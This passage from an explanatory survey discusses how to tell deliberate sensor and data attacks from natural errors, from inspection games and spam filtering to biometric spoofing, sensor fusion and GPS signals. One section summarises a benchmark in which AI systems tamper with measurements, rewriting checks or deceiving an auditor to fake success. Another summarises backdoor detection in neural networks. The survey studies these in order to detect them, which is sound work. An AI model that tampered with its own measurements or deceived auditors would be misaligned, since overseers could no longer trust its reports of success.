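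An ordinary statistical test compares measurement error with one fixed alternative, such as the loss of 6 kilograms in March. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, extend the test into a game because the inspectee chooses the alternative and can manipulate the data to conceal it. They solve models of material accountancy and of data verification, in which the inspector checks figures the inspectee reported.

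A simplified calculation shows how the choice of alternative affects detection. Suppose the inspector draws up nine monthly balances, each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 kilogram. The plant's management may divert 6 kilograms over the nine months. The inspector can test each month separately or only the nine-month total, and sets the thresholds so that either method has a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The table gives the chance of catching the diversion.

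| Inspector's test | All 6 kg taken in one month | 6 kg spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Each month separately | over 99% | 25% |
| Nine-month total | 64% | 64% |

The monthly test is much better against a thief who doesn't spread the diversion over several months. But a manager who knows that the inspector uses it will spread the diversion, and the chance of detection falls to 25%. Testing the total gives a 64% chance of detection however the manager divides the material, and no other test with the same false-alarm rate does better against an even spread. If the inspector tests the total and the manager spreads the diversion evenly, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The inspector therefore gets the "probability of the evidence under attack" by solving this game, and no archive of past diversions would have supplied it.

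To use the total, the inspector must wait nine months. Avenhaus lists early detection among an inspector's aims, along with deterrence and a high probability of detection. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, a report from the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, first solves a "static" game in which detection time does not matter and the plant's operator must fix the whole diversion plan at the start. The solution splits the problem into two parts, one that determines the diversion plan and the inspector's test, and another that determines the probability of diversion and the rate of false alarms.

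Newer sensors raise similar problems. A working reactor emits antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost any shielding, so a detector outside the building can monitor its power. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) examines how quickly such a detector would show that only five of six reactors were running. The design target is at most 5% false alarms and 10% missed alarms. According to the study, an alarm should not be the sole indicator of diversion, and detection within 30 days would leave ample time for further inspections.

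*Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) models the host country as an opponent. The signal depends on the distance between reactor and detector, and the host country can choose a near or a far position to mask a change in power. The inspectors must set their threshold so that an honest country raises a false alarm only 5% of the time, whichever distance it chose. This requires the highest threshold, which minimizes the chance of detecting a real diversion. The study acknowledges that a missed diversion is much worse than a false alarm but that the consequences of both are hard to quantify, which is a weakness of any inspection game applied to a real country.

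### Spam and the first machine-learning version

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) applied the same idea to machine learning in *Adversarial Classification*, with spam as their test case. They observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms assumed the data did not depend on what the data miner did. Spammers had already broken that assumption by adding words typical of legitimate email to their messages as soon as filters learned to recognise the words typical of spam.

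Dalvi and colleagues argued that methods for "concept drift", which retrain a model as its data change over time, do not deal with an opponent who adapts to the detector, because they do not let that change depend on the classifier. A spam filter updated weekly, for example, is always fitted to last week's spammers, who were responding to the filter from the week before.

The model assigns costs and gains to each side. The classifier incurs a cost for each feature of a message it measures, and gains or loses depending on whether its verdict is right. The adversary incurs a cost for each feature it changes, and gains if a malicious message passes as innocent. The classifier, naive Bayes, adds up the evidence from each feature and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose a spam message exceeds the threshold by 3 points. Changing one phrase would remove 2 points at a cost of 1, changing another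 would remove 1.5 points at a cost of 1, and deleting the sales link would remove 4 points at a cost of 5. The spammer's lowest-cost disguise is to change both phrases, at a total cost of 2, which is worthwhile only if getting the message through brings a gain of more than 2. The classifier can compute the same disguise and look for messages that a spammer would have altered in that way.

In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiments, a classifier built like this greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way. They let each side make only one move. The adversary responds to a classifier that does not account for one, and the classifier then responds to that adversary. They did not solve the full game because the number of possible strategies grows so fast with the number of features that computing an equilibrium is generally infeasible, and they thought it highly unrealistic to expect the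 opponent to play optimally anyway.

Dalvi's adversary tries to cause false negatives, whereas a spoofer tries to cause a false alarm. But once the alarm has sounded, working out its cause has the same structure as Dalvi's problem, because the spoofer wants a deliberate false alarm to pass as a natural error, just as the spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail.

The model assumes that both sides know all the relevant costs and that the adversary knows the classifier. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to attack it. They gave efficient methods for doing this against linear classifiers and demonstrated them on real spam data. A description of the opponent should therefore include what the attacker knows and can find out, along with the attacker's goals and costs.

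### Random inputs to biometric systems

Measurements of biometric systems show how far an attacker's success rate can be from the error rate on ordinary inputs. A biometric system checks whether a face, voice or other trait belongs to a particular user. Its false positive rate is the share of other people's samples that it accepts. A rate of 3% does not necessarily mean that an impostor has a 3% chance of getting in.

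*On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) tests an attacker who bypasses the camera or microphone and sends the classifier random numbers instead of a human sample. The attacker knows only how many numbers the classifier expects and in what range. One face-recognition system had a false positive rate of 3% but accepted 78% of these random inputs, so an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average.

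Zhao and colleagues use a one-feature example to show how a classifier can separate people correctly and still accept random inputs. If all of the user's samples lie between 0 and 0.5 and everyone else's between 0.5 and 1, a classifier that draws the line at 0.5 makes no errors on people but accepts half of all random numbers between 0 and 1. Real systems use hundreds of features, and human samples occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Training does not penalise a classifier for how it labels the rest of the space, so the classifier may assign large parts of it to the user.

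Zhao and colleagues rebuilt systems that recognize people by gait, touchscreen swipes, face or voice, each with four kinds of classifier. Nine of the 16 combinations accepted random inputs more often than their false positive rates suggested. The other seven accepted them less often on average, but particular users could still be very vulnerable. With random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, the voice system accepted 1% of random inputs overall but nearly all for one user. The attack could also work one step earlier, on the input image. One face system with a 5% error rate accepted 12% of images made of random noise.

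Zhao and colleagues used a fairly simple remedy: they added artificial noise to the training data as examples of inputs to reject. In the worst face system, the acceptance rate for random feature values fell from 78% to practically zero. The false positive rate stayed at 3%, so a person reading only that number could not have told the vulnerable system from the repaired one. Fifteen of the 16 combinations ended with an acceptance rate below their false positive rate, though this result covers only one attacker with one method.

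### Strategic errors in submitted data

A job applicant or borrower can also feed false data to an automated system, either deliberately or by mistake. In *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors*, a workshop paper at the VLDB database conference, Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025) propose scoring every known error in a table from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be intentional. They concede that separating intentional from accidental errors in general may be intractable, so they start with the attacker, ask what somebody could gain by changing the data, and then look for well-defined attacks.

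One example uses census records and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Swapping two digits in one man's capital gains, from 2635 to 6235, changes the prediction to the higher income class, as does changing another man's occupation from protective services to technical support. In a third record, a high-school graduate from Mexico becomes the holder of a doctorate from the United States, and the prediction stays the same. Neither the size of an error nor its effect is enough to establish intent, since the swapped digits look like a typing error but changed the prediction, and the doctorate looks like a lie but did not.

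The proposed score takes into account whether the person had an incentive to change the entry, how rare the false value is, how close it is to the true one, and whether a small change had a suspiciously large effect. It also matters whether the person had the opportunity to change the entry. Applicants usually state their own income, but a public authority assigns their tax number, so an error in the tax number is more likely to come from the data pipeline. Opportunity matters for a false sensor reading too, since a passer-by can shine a light at a camera but normally cannot edit the car's log.

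The paper is a research plan and reports no test of the score. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues plan to evaluate it by inserting errors into existing datasets, so that they know which errors they designed as manipulation. They accept that an attacker who fully knows the data and its usual errors can imitate those errors closely enough to defeat most of their clues.

### Staged contests

In a staged contest, the organisers also insert the errors themselves. They create the attacks, record which inputs they tampered with, and give the inputs to competing detectors without the labels. They can then use the record to count every mistake the detectors make.

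LivDet is a long-running contest for software that distinguishes live fingers from fakes. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports on the contest's ninth edition. The organisers collected 1,750 images of genuine fingers on each of two optical scanners and made fakes from materials such as latex and glue. They made some fakes from a mould that the "victim" cooperated in providing, and others with ScreenSpoof, which reconstructs a fingerprint from a trace left on a smartphone screen. For the first time, they gave the competitors no training data, so each team had to find its own and could not tune its software to the contest.

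Three detectors competed on these scanners. In the challenge that combined detection with recognising the user, they made the following errors.

| Detector | Genuine fingers called fake | Fakes called genuine |
|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Derm C | 1.0% | 96.2% |
| jiiov | 1.3% | 27.3% |

Error rates depended heavily on the method of attack, and also on the set-up. On each scanner, jiiov let through about 7% of cooperative fakes, which are made with the victim's help, but nearly half of the fakes made with ScreenSpoof. Derm C let through almost all of the cooperative fakes in this challenge but only 1% to 3% in another challenge of the same contest. A single error rate is therefore a poor guide to a detector.

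A separate track for fingerprints photographed with a phone had one entrant, Derm CL. It was at least 95% accurate on iPhone and Samsung images, but it misclassified 93% of genuine fingers as fake on images from a Huawei phone, a model missing from its training data. These false alarms were natural errors, and an unfamiliar camera was enough to cause them.

Orrù and colleagues also altered images of fakes digitally, using a different neural network to compute changes that might make them pass as genuine. For one material, the share of fakes that jiiov accepted rose from 31% to 78%, while the share that UNIFESP accepted fell from 27% to 1%. They call these attacks relatively naive, since the attacks used no knowledge of any competitor's software, and expect that better ones could do much more damage.

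The 2025 face-recognition contest at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) used only digital attacks. The organisers supplied labelled examples of ten attack methods, then tested the entries on a private set with four methods, three of them new to the competitors (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*). The organisers computed the attacks against a publicly available face-recognition model, which stood in for the competitors' unknown systems.

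In the track for detecting altered images, the winning entry missed 0.19% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean images. Another entry wrongly flagged only 0.43% of clean images but missed 8.73% of attacks. All the detectors had trouble with one of the new attack methods, a plain grid of black lines across the face. In a second track, teams built face-recognition systems meant to withstand attacks. The grid prevented the best overall system from recognising people in 71% of attempts, while one of the more sophisticated methods did so in 14%.

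The cause of the grid is hard to identify. Tremoço and colleagues chose some of their test attacks because they resemble ordinary image degradation, and a wire fence or a failing display could presumably also put dark lines across a face. The contest organisers count the image as an attack because they drew the lines, and only their record makes that label certain.

Contest results may not carry over to the field, partly because organisers choose how many attacks to include. If the winning detector had the same error rates at a border crossing where one image in 1,000 was an attack, it would flag about 35 clean images for every attack it flagged, so a flagged image would have about a 3% chance of being an attack. The clean images in the contest were also of good quality, similar to visa photographs. Good results on such images don't show that the detector can tell attacks from photographs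 taken through a dirty lens, which is what an investigator of false alarms needs it to do.

The opponents were artificial too. The organisers of both contests risked no penalty, and they fixed their methods in advance instead of revising an attack after seeing which detector had caught it. Real attackers can revise their attacks this way, and researchers have done so against detectors of manipulated images. Some real attackers are less capable than the organisers, so a detector could also do better in the field than in the contest. The results are best read as a detector's performance against particular opponents, and a buyer would have to compare those opponents' methods with those of the attackers they expect.

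### Attacks that leave impossible traces

Some attacks seem detectable without a model of the opponent. If a ship's reported position jumps 300 kilometres in a minute, the ship can't have made that journey, so an analyst can reject the report without considering anyone's motives. When natural errors never produce a particular trace, the likelihood ratio favours spoofing so strongly that even a very low prior probability of spoofing hardly matters.

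The argument is sound for such traces, but they are rarer than they seem. If two ships transmit the same identity number by mistake, the recorded track can show a jump that no ship could make. The jump proves that the track is false, but not that someone falsified it. To prove spoofing, a trace has to be one that neither the real object nor faulty equipment could produce.

Even then, the check catches only attackers who cannot avoid leaving the trace or do not bother to. A spoofer who knows about the speed check can move the false ship at a plausible 12 knots. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues describe the same limit for data errors, where a well-informed manipulator keeps values within plausible ranges. An analyst who finds no impossible trace has ruled out the careless attackers. The larger their share of the likely attackers, the more this lowers the probability of an attack.

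Checks for such traces can still help because they reduce the attacker's options. In the inspection game, suppose technical limits allow the attacker to produce only large discrepancies, and a fifth of natural discrepancies are large. The operator can then accept all the small discrepancies and investigate 20% of the large ones. A large discrepancy still has a 1 in 20 chance of being an attack, but the attack rate falls from 0.26% of days to 0.05%.

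## Comparing detectors and sensors that should agree

An attacker who faces two instruments has to deceive both or accept that their readings will conflict. A second instrument also helps an investigator calculate the likelihood ratio, which depends on how often natural errors occur. Without ground truth, nobody can count a detector's errors directly, but comparing two detectors over many scenes lets an investigator estimate their error rates and sometimes discover that their mistakes have a common cause.

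### Estimating error rates without ground truth

The simplest way to check a detector is to compare it with a better one and treat the better one as always correct. Walter and Irwig warn that this biases the estimated error rates of the detector under test. Suppose an engineer checks a camera against a LiDAR in 1,000 street scenes, of which 100 contain a pedestrian. The camera finds all 100 pedestrians, but the LiDAR misses ten. The engineer counts ten correct reports by the camera as false alarms, and may look for a fault or an attacker that does not exist.

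Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect medical tests together, without treating either as the truth. The same arithmetic applies to two pedestrian detectors, A and B. Over many scenes, an engineer can count how often both report a pedestrian, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The four proportions add up to 1, so they amount to three independent observations. There are five unknowns: the false positive rates $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$, the miss rates $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, and the prevalence $\theta$, which is the share of scenes that really contain a pedestrian. If the detectors err independently, the probability that both report a pedestrian is

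$$P(\text{both}) = \theta(1-\beta_A)(1-\beta_B) + (1-\theta)\,\alpha_A\alpha_B$$

and the other three proportions have similar formulas.

Counting how often two detectors agree and disagree gives only three independent numbers, which cannot determine five unknowns: the share of scenes that contain a pedestrian, and each detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose that in 100 scenes both detectors report a pedestrian 18 times, A alone 12 times, B alone 12 times, and neither 58 times. Perhaps 50 scenes contain a pedestrian, and each detector misses 40% of pedestrians but never raises a false alarm. Or perhaps only 20 scenes contain one, and each detector misses 10% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 15% of empty scenes. If the detectors err independently, both explanations give exactly these expected counts.

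Hui and Walter add a second population with a different prevalence, such as a quieter road. This adds three observations but only one unknown, the new population's prevalence, for a total of six observations and six unknowns. The two explanations imply different counts on the quiet road. If the detectors never raise false alarms, every report comes from a real pedestrian, and joint reports will still outnumber A's lone reports by three to two. If they raise false alarms in 15% of empty scenes, and 5% of scenes on the quiet road contain a pedestrian, each 100 scenes will produce about 6 joint reports and 13 lone reports from each detector. A second road with the same prevalence would only repeat the first road's three numbers.

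In general, $R$ detectors in $S$ populations give $(2^R-1)S$ observations for $2R+S$ unknowns.

| Detectors | Populations | Observations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

With six observations for six unknowns, none are left over to test the assumptions behind the formulas. A third road would leave two spare observations to test them. A second solution, with "pedestrian" and "empty" swapped, fits the data equally well but makes two good detectors look nearly always wrong. The engineer has to exclude it by assuming that at least one detector does better than chance.

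Hui and Walter tried the method on two tuberculosis tests, the established Mantoux and the newer Tine. The tests disagreed on 13 of 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 68 of 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. From the test results alone, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease. They also estimated false positive rates of 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1%.

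They checked part of this result against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test missed 3.3%, both close to the estimates. But these patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and because they all had tuberculosis, they can't be used to check the false positive rates.

*Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, a 2005 article in Preventive Veterinary Medicine, evaluates the assumptions behind these formulas. Each detector's error rates must be the same in every population. Fog over only one of the two roads would break this assumption, as would an attacker who targets only one. The detectors must also err independently given the truth. In an empty scene, for example, knowing that A has raised a false alarm must not change the probability that B has too. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests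 with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example is less convincing by that standard, because Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests on the arm.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

Detectors with independent errors should rarely be wrong together. Suppose A has a natural false positive rate of 1% and B one of 2%, and an engineer runs both on 10,000 scenes known to be empty. A should raise about 100 false alarms and B about 200. The expected number of scenes in which both do so is

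$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

If the engineer finds 50 joint errors, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and something must be affecting both detectors. It could be an attacker or the weather. The table compares two invented cases. In one, fog covers 100 of the scenes, and each detector raises a false alarm in 70% of them. In the other, the weather has no effect, but somebody projects a pedestrian into 49 scenes chosen at random and fools both detectors each time.

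| | Fog in 100 scenes | Projections in 49 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms by A | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms by B | 200 | 200 |
| Joint false alarms | about 49 | about 50 |
| Joint false alarms outside the 100 foggy scenes | fewer than 1 | about 49 |

Fog and an attack can produce almost the same number of errors in each detector and almost the same number of joint errors. Removing the foggy scenes distinguishes the two, because if fog was the cause, the detectors no longer err together more often than chance predicts. An engineer can repeat this check for every shared natural cause they can think of, such as low sun or a common power supply. If the excess joint errors remain, an attack becomes more probable, but so does a natural cause that nobody has thought of. An attacker who knows about the check can also evade it by attacking only in fog.

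Image classifiers often share causes of error, even when they don't share weather or wiring. For example, networks of quite different designs misclassified the photographs in ImageNet-A. Two networks trained on similar pictures may have learned the same misleading associations. A camera and a radar are a better pair because they depend on different physical effects, although a shared clock or shared software can still make both fail at once.

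Shared false alarms also distort the error rates that Hui and Walter's formulas produce, because the formulas treat any agreement beyond chance as a sign of something real in the scene. If neither detector ever misses a pedestrian, real or projected, the formulas count the 49 projections as real pedestrians. The estimated false positive rates are then too low, at about 0.5% instead of 1% for A and about 1.5% instead of 2% for B.

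### When instruments disagree

If two instruments that normally agree start to differ, one of them may be wrong, or the process that connects what they measure may have changed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes each quantity's true value from its observed reading. In a measurement anomaly, only the reading is wrong, so the true value and everything that depends on it are unaffected. In a mechanistic anomaly, the process that generates the true value has changed, and the change can spread to other quantities.

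Suppose a pump fills a tank, and the flow meter between them suddenly shows zero. If the tank keeps filling at the usual rate, the meter is wrong. If the level stops rising, the flow has probably stopped. This comparison helps show whether an alarm was false, but not whether someone caused it deliberately, since a broken wire and a forged message can both set the reading to zero.

The distinction also becomes less clear under automatic control. In the model just described, a wrong reading cannot affect the process because nothing depends on it. A controller acts on readings, so a wrong one can change the process, as when the faulty thermometer in the heating loop discussed earlier actually made the tank cooler.

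### Allowing for transient faults

Healthy sensors also disagree sometimes, for instance when a GPS receiver enters a tunnel or a wheel slips on snow. In *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (2015), Park, Ivanov and colleagues designed a method that tolerates such brief errors and raises an alarm only when a sensor is wrong more often than a healthy one should be. They extended the work in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (2017).

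The method applies to several sensors that measure the same quantity, such as a vehicle's speed. Each sensor reports an interval. If the GPS measures 1.0 metre per second with an error bound of 0.2, its interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. A reading is faulty when the true speed lies outside its interval.

An older method, which Park and colleagues wanted to improve on, assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ sensors are wrong at any moment. It computes a "fusion interval", the smallest interval that contains every point lying in at least $n-f$ of the sensors' intervals. It flags any sensor whose interval doesn't touch the fusion interval as compromised, so a single bad reading in a tunnel is enough to flag a healthy GPS receiver.

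Park and colleagues instead describe each sensor $i$ by three numbers: its error bound $\varepsilon_i$, a window length $w_i$, and the largest number $e_i$ of faulty readings that a healthy sensor may produce in any $w_i$ consecutive readings. Some manufacturers supply these limits. The method compares sensors in pairs because nobody can count a sensor's faulty readings directly without knowing the true speed.

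1. If two sensors' intervals do not overlap, at least one of the two readings must be faulty, because the true speed cannot lie in both intervals. This is a *weak inconsistency*, and it occurs when the measurements differ by more than $\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_j$.
2. The method counts weak inconsistencies over the shorter of the two sensors' windows. If there are more than $e_i+e_j$, the pair is *strongly inconsistent*. At least one of the two sensors must have exceeded its limit.
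3. Any strong inconsistency raises an alarm that some sensor is under attack.
4. To identify the sensor, the method assumes that an attacker controls at most $a$ sensors. It blames any sensor that has been strongly inconsistent with more than $a$ others, because if that sensor were healthy, all of those others would have to be under attack.

Park and colleagues obtained limits for a small robot that illustrate the rule. The GPS has an error bound of 0.19 metres per second and may exceed it in 9 of 50 readings. The left wheel sensor has a bound of 0.195 and may exceed it in 11 of 50. If the GPS measures 1.5 metres per second and the wheel sensor 1.0, the difference is larger than the sum of the two bounds, 0.385, so at least one sensor must have exceeded its bound. The two sensors are allowed a combined 20 such errors in 50 readings, so the detector raises the alarm at the twenty-first disagreement.

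In the paper's example, each of four sensors is allowed one wrong reading in any three. Sensor 4 disagrees with the others in the first round, sensor 2 in the second and sensor 3 in the third. The older method flags all three as compromised. The new method avoids this false alarm because no pair has been inconsistent more than twice.

In another example, an attacker controls sensors 3 and 4 out of five, and the method assumes that at most two sensors are attacked. By the sixth round, sensor 3 has been strongly inconsistent with three sensors (1, 2 and 5), which is more than the limit of two, so the method identifies it as attacked and removes it. The limit for the remaining sensors then drops to one. Sensor 4 is strongly inconsistent with two others, so the method identifies it as attacked too.

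### Experiments on a robot

Park and colleagues tested the method on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle that can derive its speed from a GPS receiver and from sensors on its left and right wheels. To find the limits for each sensor, they drove it in straight lines at a steady 1 metre per second over grass, asphalt and snow for a total of four minutes, which gave 2,400 readings per sensor. They then counted how many readings would be faulty under different error bounds. As the bound shrinks, this number rises slowly while the bound excludes only occasional large errors, then quickly once it begins to exclude ordinary noise. They set the limit near the point where the number starts to rise quickly.

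They recorded 17 more test runs, each with about 500 readings per sensor. They measured false alarms on the unaltered recordings, then simulated attacks by changing one sensor's data. A bias attack added a constant 0.8 metres per second, and a random attack added a varying amount between 0 and 0.8. In a greedy attack, the attacker saw the other sensors' readings and chose false readings that made the fusion interval as wide as possible. The table shows the percentage of checks that raised an alarm.

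| Method | No attack | Bias attack | Random attack | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.06 | 62.74 | 4.91 | 0 |
| New method, window of 10 readings | 0.64 | 99.74 | 36.10 | 0.48 |
| New method, window of 50 | 0 | 100 | 93.30 | 0 |
| New method, window of 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With longer windows, the method raised fewer false alarms and caught more of the bias and random attacks, but its alarms came slightly later. It almost never caught the greedy attack. When Park and colleagues varied the error bounds from half to one and a half times their chosen values, detection of the greedy attack remained no better than chance.

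The 2017 article adds simulations of 200 systems with 15 sensors each, seven of them under attack. Some versions of the new method could now detect the greedy attack, probably because an attacker finds it harder to stay consistent with so many other sensors. However, Park and colleagues generated the healthy sensors' data to stay within the limits, so the simulations cannot show what happens when the limits are wrong. In the robot experiment, the older method raised its few false alarms because the natural error was larger in the test runs than in the four minutes of training.

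### What the rule means by an attack

The rule is *sound*, which Park and colleagues explain to mean that it raises no false alarms if the limits are correct. This depends on their unusual definition of an "attacked" sensor as one that exceeds its limit at any time, which they state covers both permanent faults and deliberate attacks. If the limits are correct, an alarm therefore shows that some sensor was wrong too often, but not that anyone tampered with it.

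To simulate the bias attack, the researchers added 0.8 metres per second to every reading of one sensor. A damaged wheel sensor with a constant error of the same size would produce the same data, so the rule would flag it as an attack just as often. The likelihood ratio of the alarm for these two causes is therefore 1. A GPS receiver in an unusually long tunnel could also exceed its limit without any attack.

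An attacker who stays within the limits raises no alarm. In a window of 200 readings, or 20 seconds, the rule allows 10 wrong readings from the GPS and 36 from the left wheel sensor. An attacker who controls the GPS can exceed its allowance of 10 because the rule only compares sensors in pairs. If the wheel sensors make no errors, the attacker can send GPS readings that contradict them 46 times in every 200 before the rule raises an alarm.

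Even the official allowance of 10 readings lasts a second, which might be long enough for an attacker to cause sudden braking. Park and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can always disguise false readings as a fault, however a fault is defined.

They limit the damage without trying to identify the cause. From the limits for each sensor, they calculate how often too many sensors can be wrong at once. For the robot, with a window of ten rounds, two or more of the three sensors can be wrong together in at most three of those rounds. The system therefore keeps the last ten fusion intervals and uses a model of the vehicle to update the older ones to the present. It then takes the smallest interval containing every point that lies in at least seven of them. This *filtered* interval always contains the true speed, provided the model is right and every sensor, attacked or not, stays within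 its limits.

The resulting estimate is less precise. With a window of 200, the fusion interval averaged 0.263 metres per second in width. The filtered interval averaged 0.334 if the researchers assumed that speed could drift by at most 0.001 metres per second between readings, and 0.673 if they allowed 0.005. A vehicle could still use such an estimate to drive cautiously while the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

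### When one actor controls most or all of the sensors

Comparing sensors can single out the wrong one when an attacker controls the majority. Suppose an attacker makes the robot's GPS and left wheel sensor both report 2 metres per second, while the right wheel sensor correctly reports 1. A method that assumes at most one sensor is under attack will flag the right wheel sensor, because it disagrees with the other two, and remove the only correct source of data. Park and colleagues point out that comparing pairs of sensors cannot identify which are under attack when all of them, or all but one, may be.

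An attacker who controls all three sensors can make each one report 2 metres per second, and the method will find nothing wrong. Agreement is then equally likely whether the report is true or false. Liu and colleagues' attack on a power grid showed that the attacker may not even need to control every instrument.

AI systems could create this situation without an outside attacker. Developers often train an AI system by rewarding it when measurements indicate that it has done its task. If the system can influence those measurements, it may get the reward by altering them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which several measurements all report success although the task has failed. The paper calls these cases *fake positives*, and cases of genuine success *real positives*.

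Their four datasets consist of text. Each example describes a situation, comes with several yes-or-no measurements, and has a true answer that the researchers hide during training.

- In "diamond in a vault", short computer programs may remove a diamond from a virtual vault. The measurements check for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in a printed list of the contents. A program can take the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the other two checks.
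- In "generated stories", an AI plans to reach a profit target, and an auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and examines the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to deceive the auditor instead of making the money. The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories and also judged what each check would find and whether the AI would really succeed.
- In "text properties", a list of rules determines how to rewrite a passage. The task is to tell whether one particular rule applied, when other rules can leave similar traces in the result.
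- In "function correctness", a program may pass all of its tests and still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first passes tests that use 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Each dataset has a *trusted* part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part, in which they sometimes do not. The split represents a supervisor who understands simple cases well enough to rule out tampering but cannot check the harder ones. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives.

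Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They reasoned that predicting them well may require computing whether the diamond is still there, and that the answer might be found in the model's internal numbers. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, on those numbers.

The probe that most directly compares measurements learns from failed tampering, such as when somebody hacks only one of two security cameras and the pictures contradict each other. The researchers trained it to separate untrusted examples with contradictory measurements from trusted examples, then used it to look for similar signs in cases where all the measurements agreed. They trained another probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, hoping that the fake positives would look least like the trusted ones.

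Roger and colleagues scored each technique by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. On the diamond dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and the probe for strangeness 0.91. They are inconsistent about how these results compare with a probe trained on the true answers, writing in one place that no technique came close to that probe and in another that four did. The probe for evidence of tampering was also the best on the stories, though far from perfect. It beat the simple alternatives on text properties, but no technique beat them on function correctness.

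These results suggest that investigators can keep looking for tampering even when the measurements agree, if they can examine a model that predicts those measurements. The results are weaker evidence about a determined opponent, because the researchers wrote the tampering into fixed datasets and no AI system tried to avoid detection. The researchers also note that looking for signs of tampering works less well when a third party interferes. An AI that protects the measurements from an outsider may leave the same signs as one that falsifies them.

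The benchmarks have no separate category for natural sensor error. Roger and colleagues define measurement tampering as a case where the measurements are so robust that they could not all fail together by chance. This definition excludes shared causes of error, such as fog or faulty converters, that make joint errors hard to interpret elsewhere. Some of the data still includes innocent mistakes. In the text properties data, measurements can contradict each other by chance, and in the function correctness data, an ordinary bug can make a program fail some tests and pass others. The function that doubles its first number counts as a fake positive, but it looks like a programmer's slip. The benchmarks test whether a technique can tell real success from false success, but not whether it can tell if a false success was accidental or deliberate.

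### Looking inside the detector

Later research, under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*, has extended the idea of examining a model's internal processing. Here "mechanistic" refers to the computation inside a neural network, not to a physical process as in the pump example. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many ways to flag unusual behaviour from internal features. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They conclude that such techniques may be useful when little is at stake but need further progress before anyone relies on them for more serious purposes.

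*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) comes closer to the question of cause. Its main test concerns backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants in a network during training. A network with a backdoor might classify ordinary pictures correctly but report an aeroplane whenever a small checkerboard pattern appears, so that answer could come from either a real aeroplane or the pattern.

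Keenan and colleagues tell these apart by making many small random changes to the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. After each change, they measure how well the network still supports its original answer for the suspicious picture and how well it does on a small set of trusted pictures. The two results should rise and fall together if the network handles the suspicious picture normally, but less closely if the answer depends on a backdoor, because changing the parameters that matter to the backdoor can have little effect on ordinary pictures.

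The method had an average effectiveness score of 0.93 on a standard collection of backdoor attacks against image networks, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked on language models whose makers had disguised the models' internal activity, where several other methods failed.

A smaller result is more relevant to false alarms. In one image network, pictures with a backdoor pattern, pictures altered to fool the network and pictures of unfamiliar things formed separate groups. Unfamiliar pictures are a common source of natural error, so this is a hint that natural and deliberate errors can leave different traces inside a detector. Keenan and colleagues describe the evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary. Their method also examines only how the network processes its input. If somebody projects a lifelike picture of a person onto the road, the network may recognise it in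 the same way as a real pedestrian, and its internal processing would then look normal.

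## Traces of manipulation in the signal or image

To make a detector report something false, an attacker has to add something to the scene or the data, such as a radio signal, a patch of light or altered pixels. What the attacker adds may differ measurably from anything nature produces, even if the detector's report looks the same. Engineers are most likely to find the difference when they know exactly what the genuine signal should look like, as they do in satellite navigation.

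### Echoes and forged navigation signals

A navigation satellite transmits a long, fixed sequence of +1s and −1s. The receiver generates the same sequence, slides its copy along the incoming signal and computes how well the two match at each position. This measure, called the correlation, forms a symmetrical peak where the sequences line up. The position of the peak shows how long the signal took to arrive, and the receiver uses the arrival times of several satellites' signals to work out where it is.

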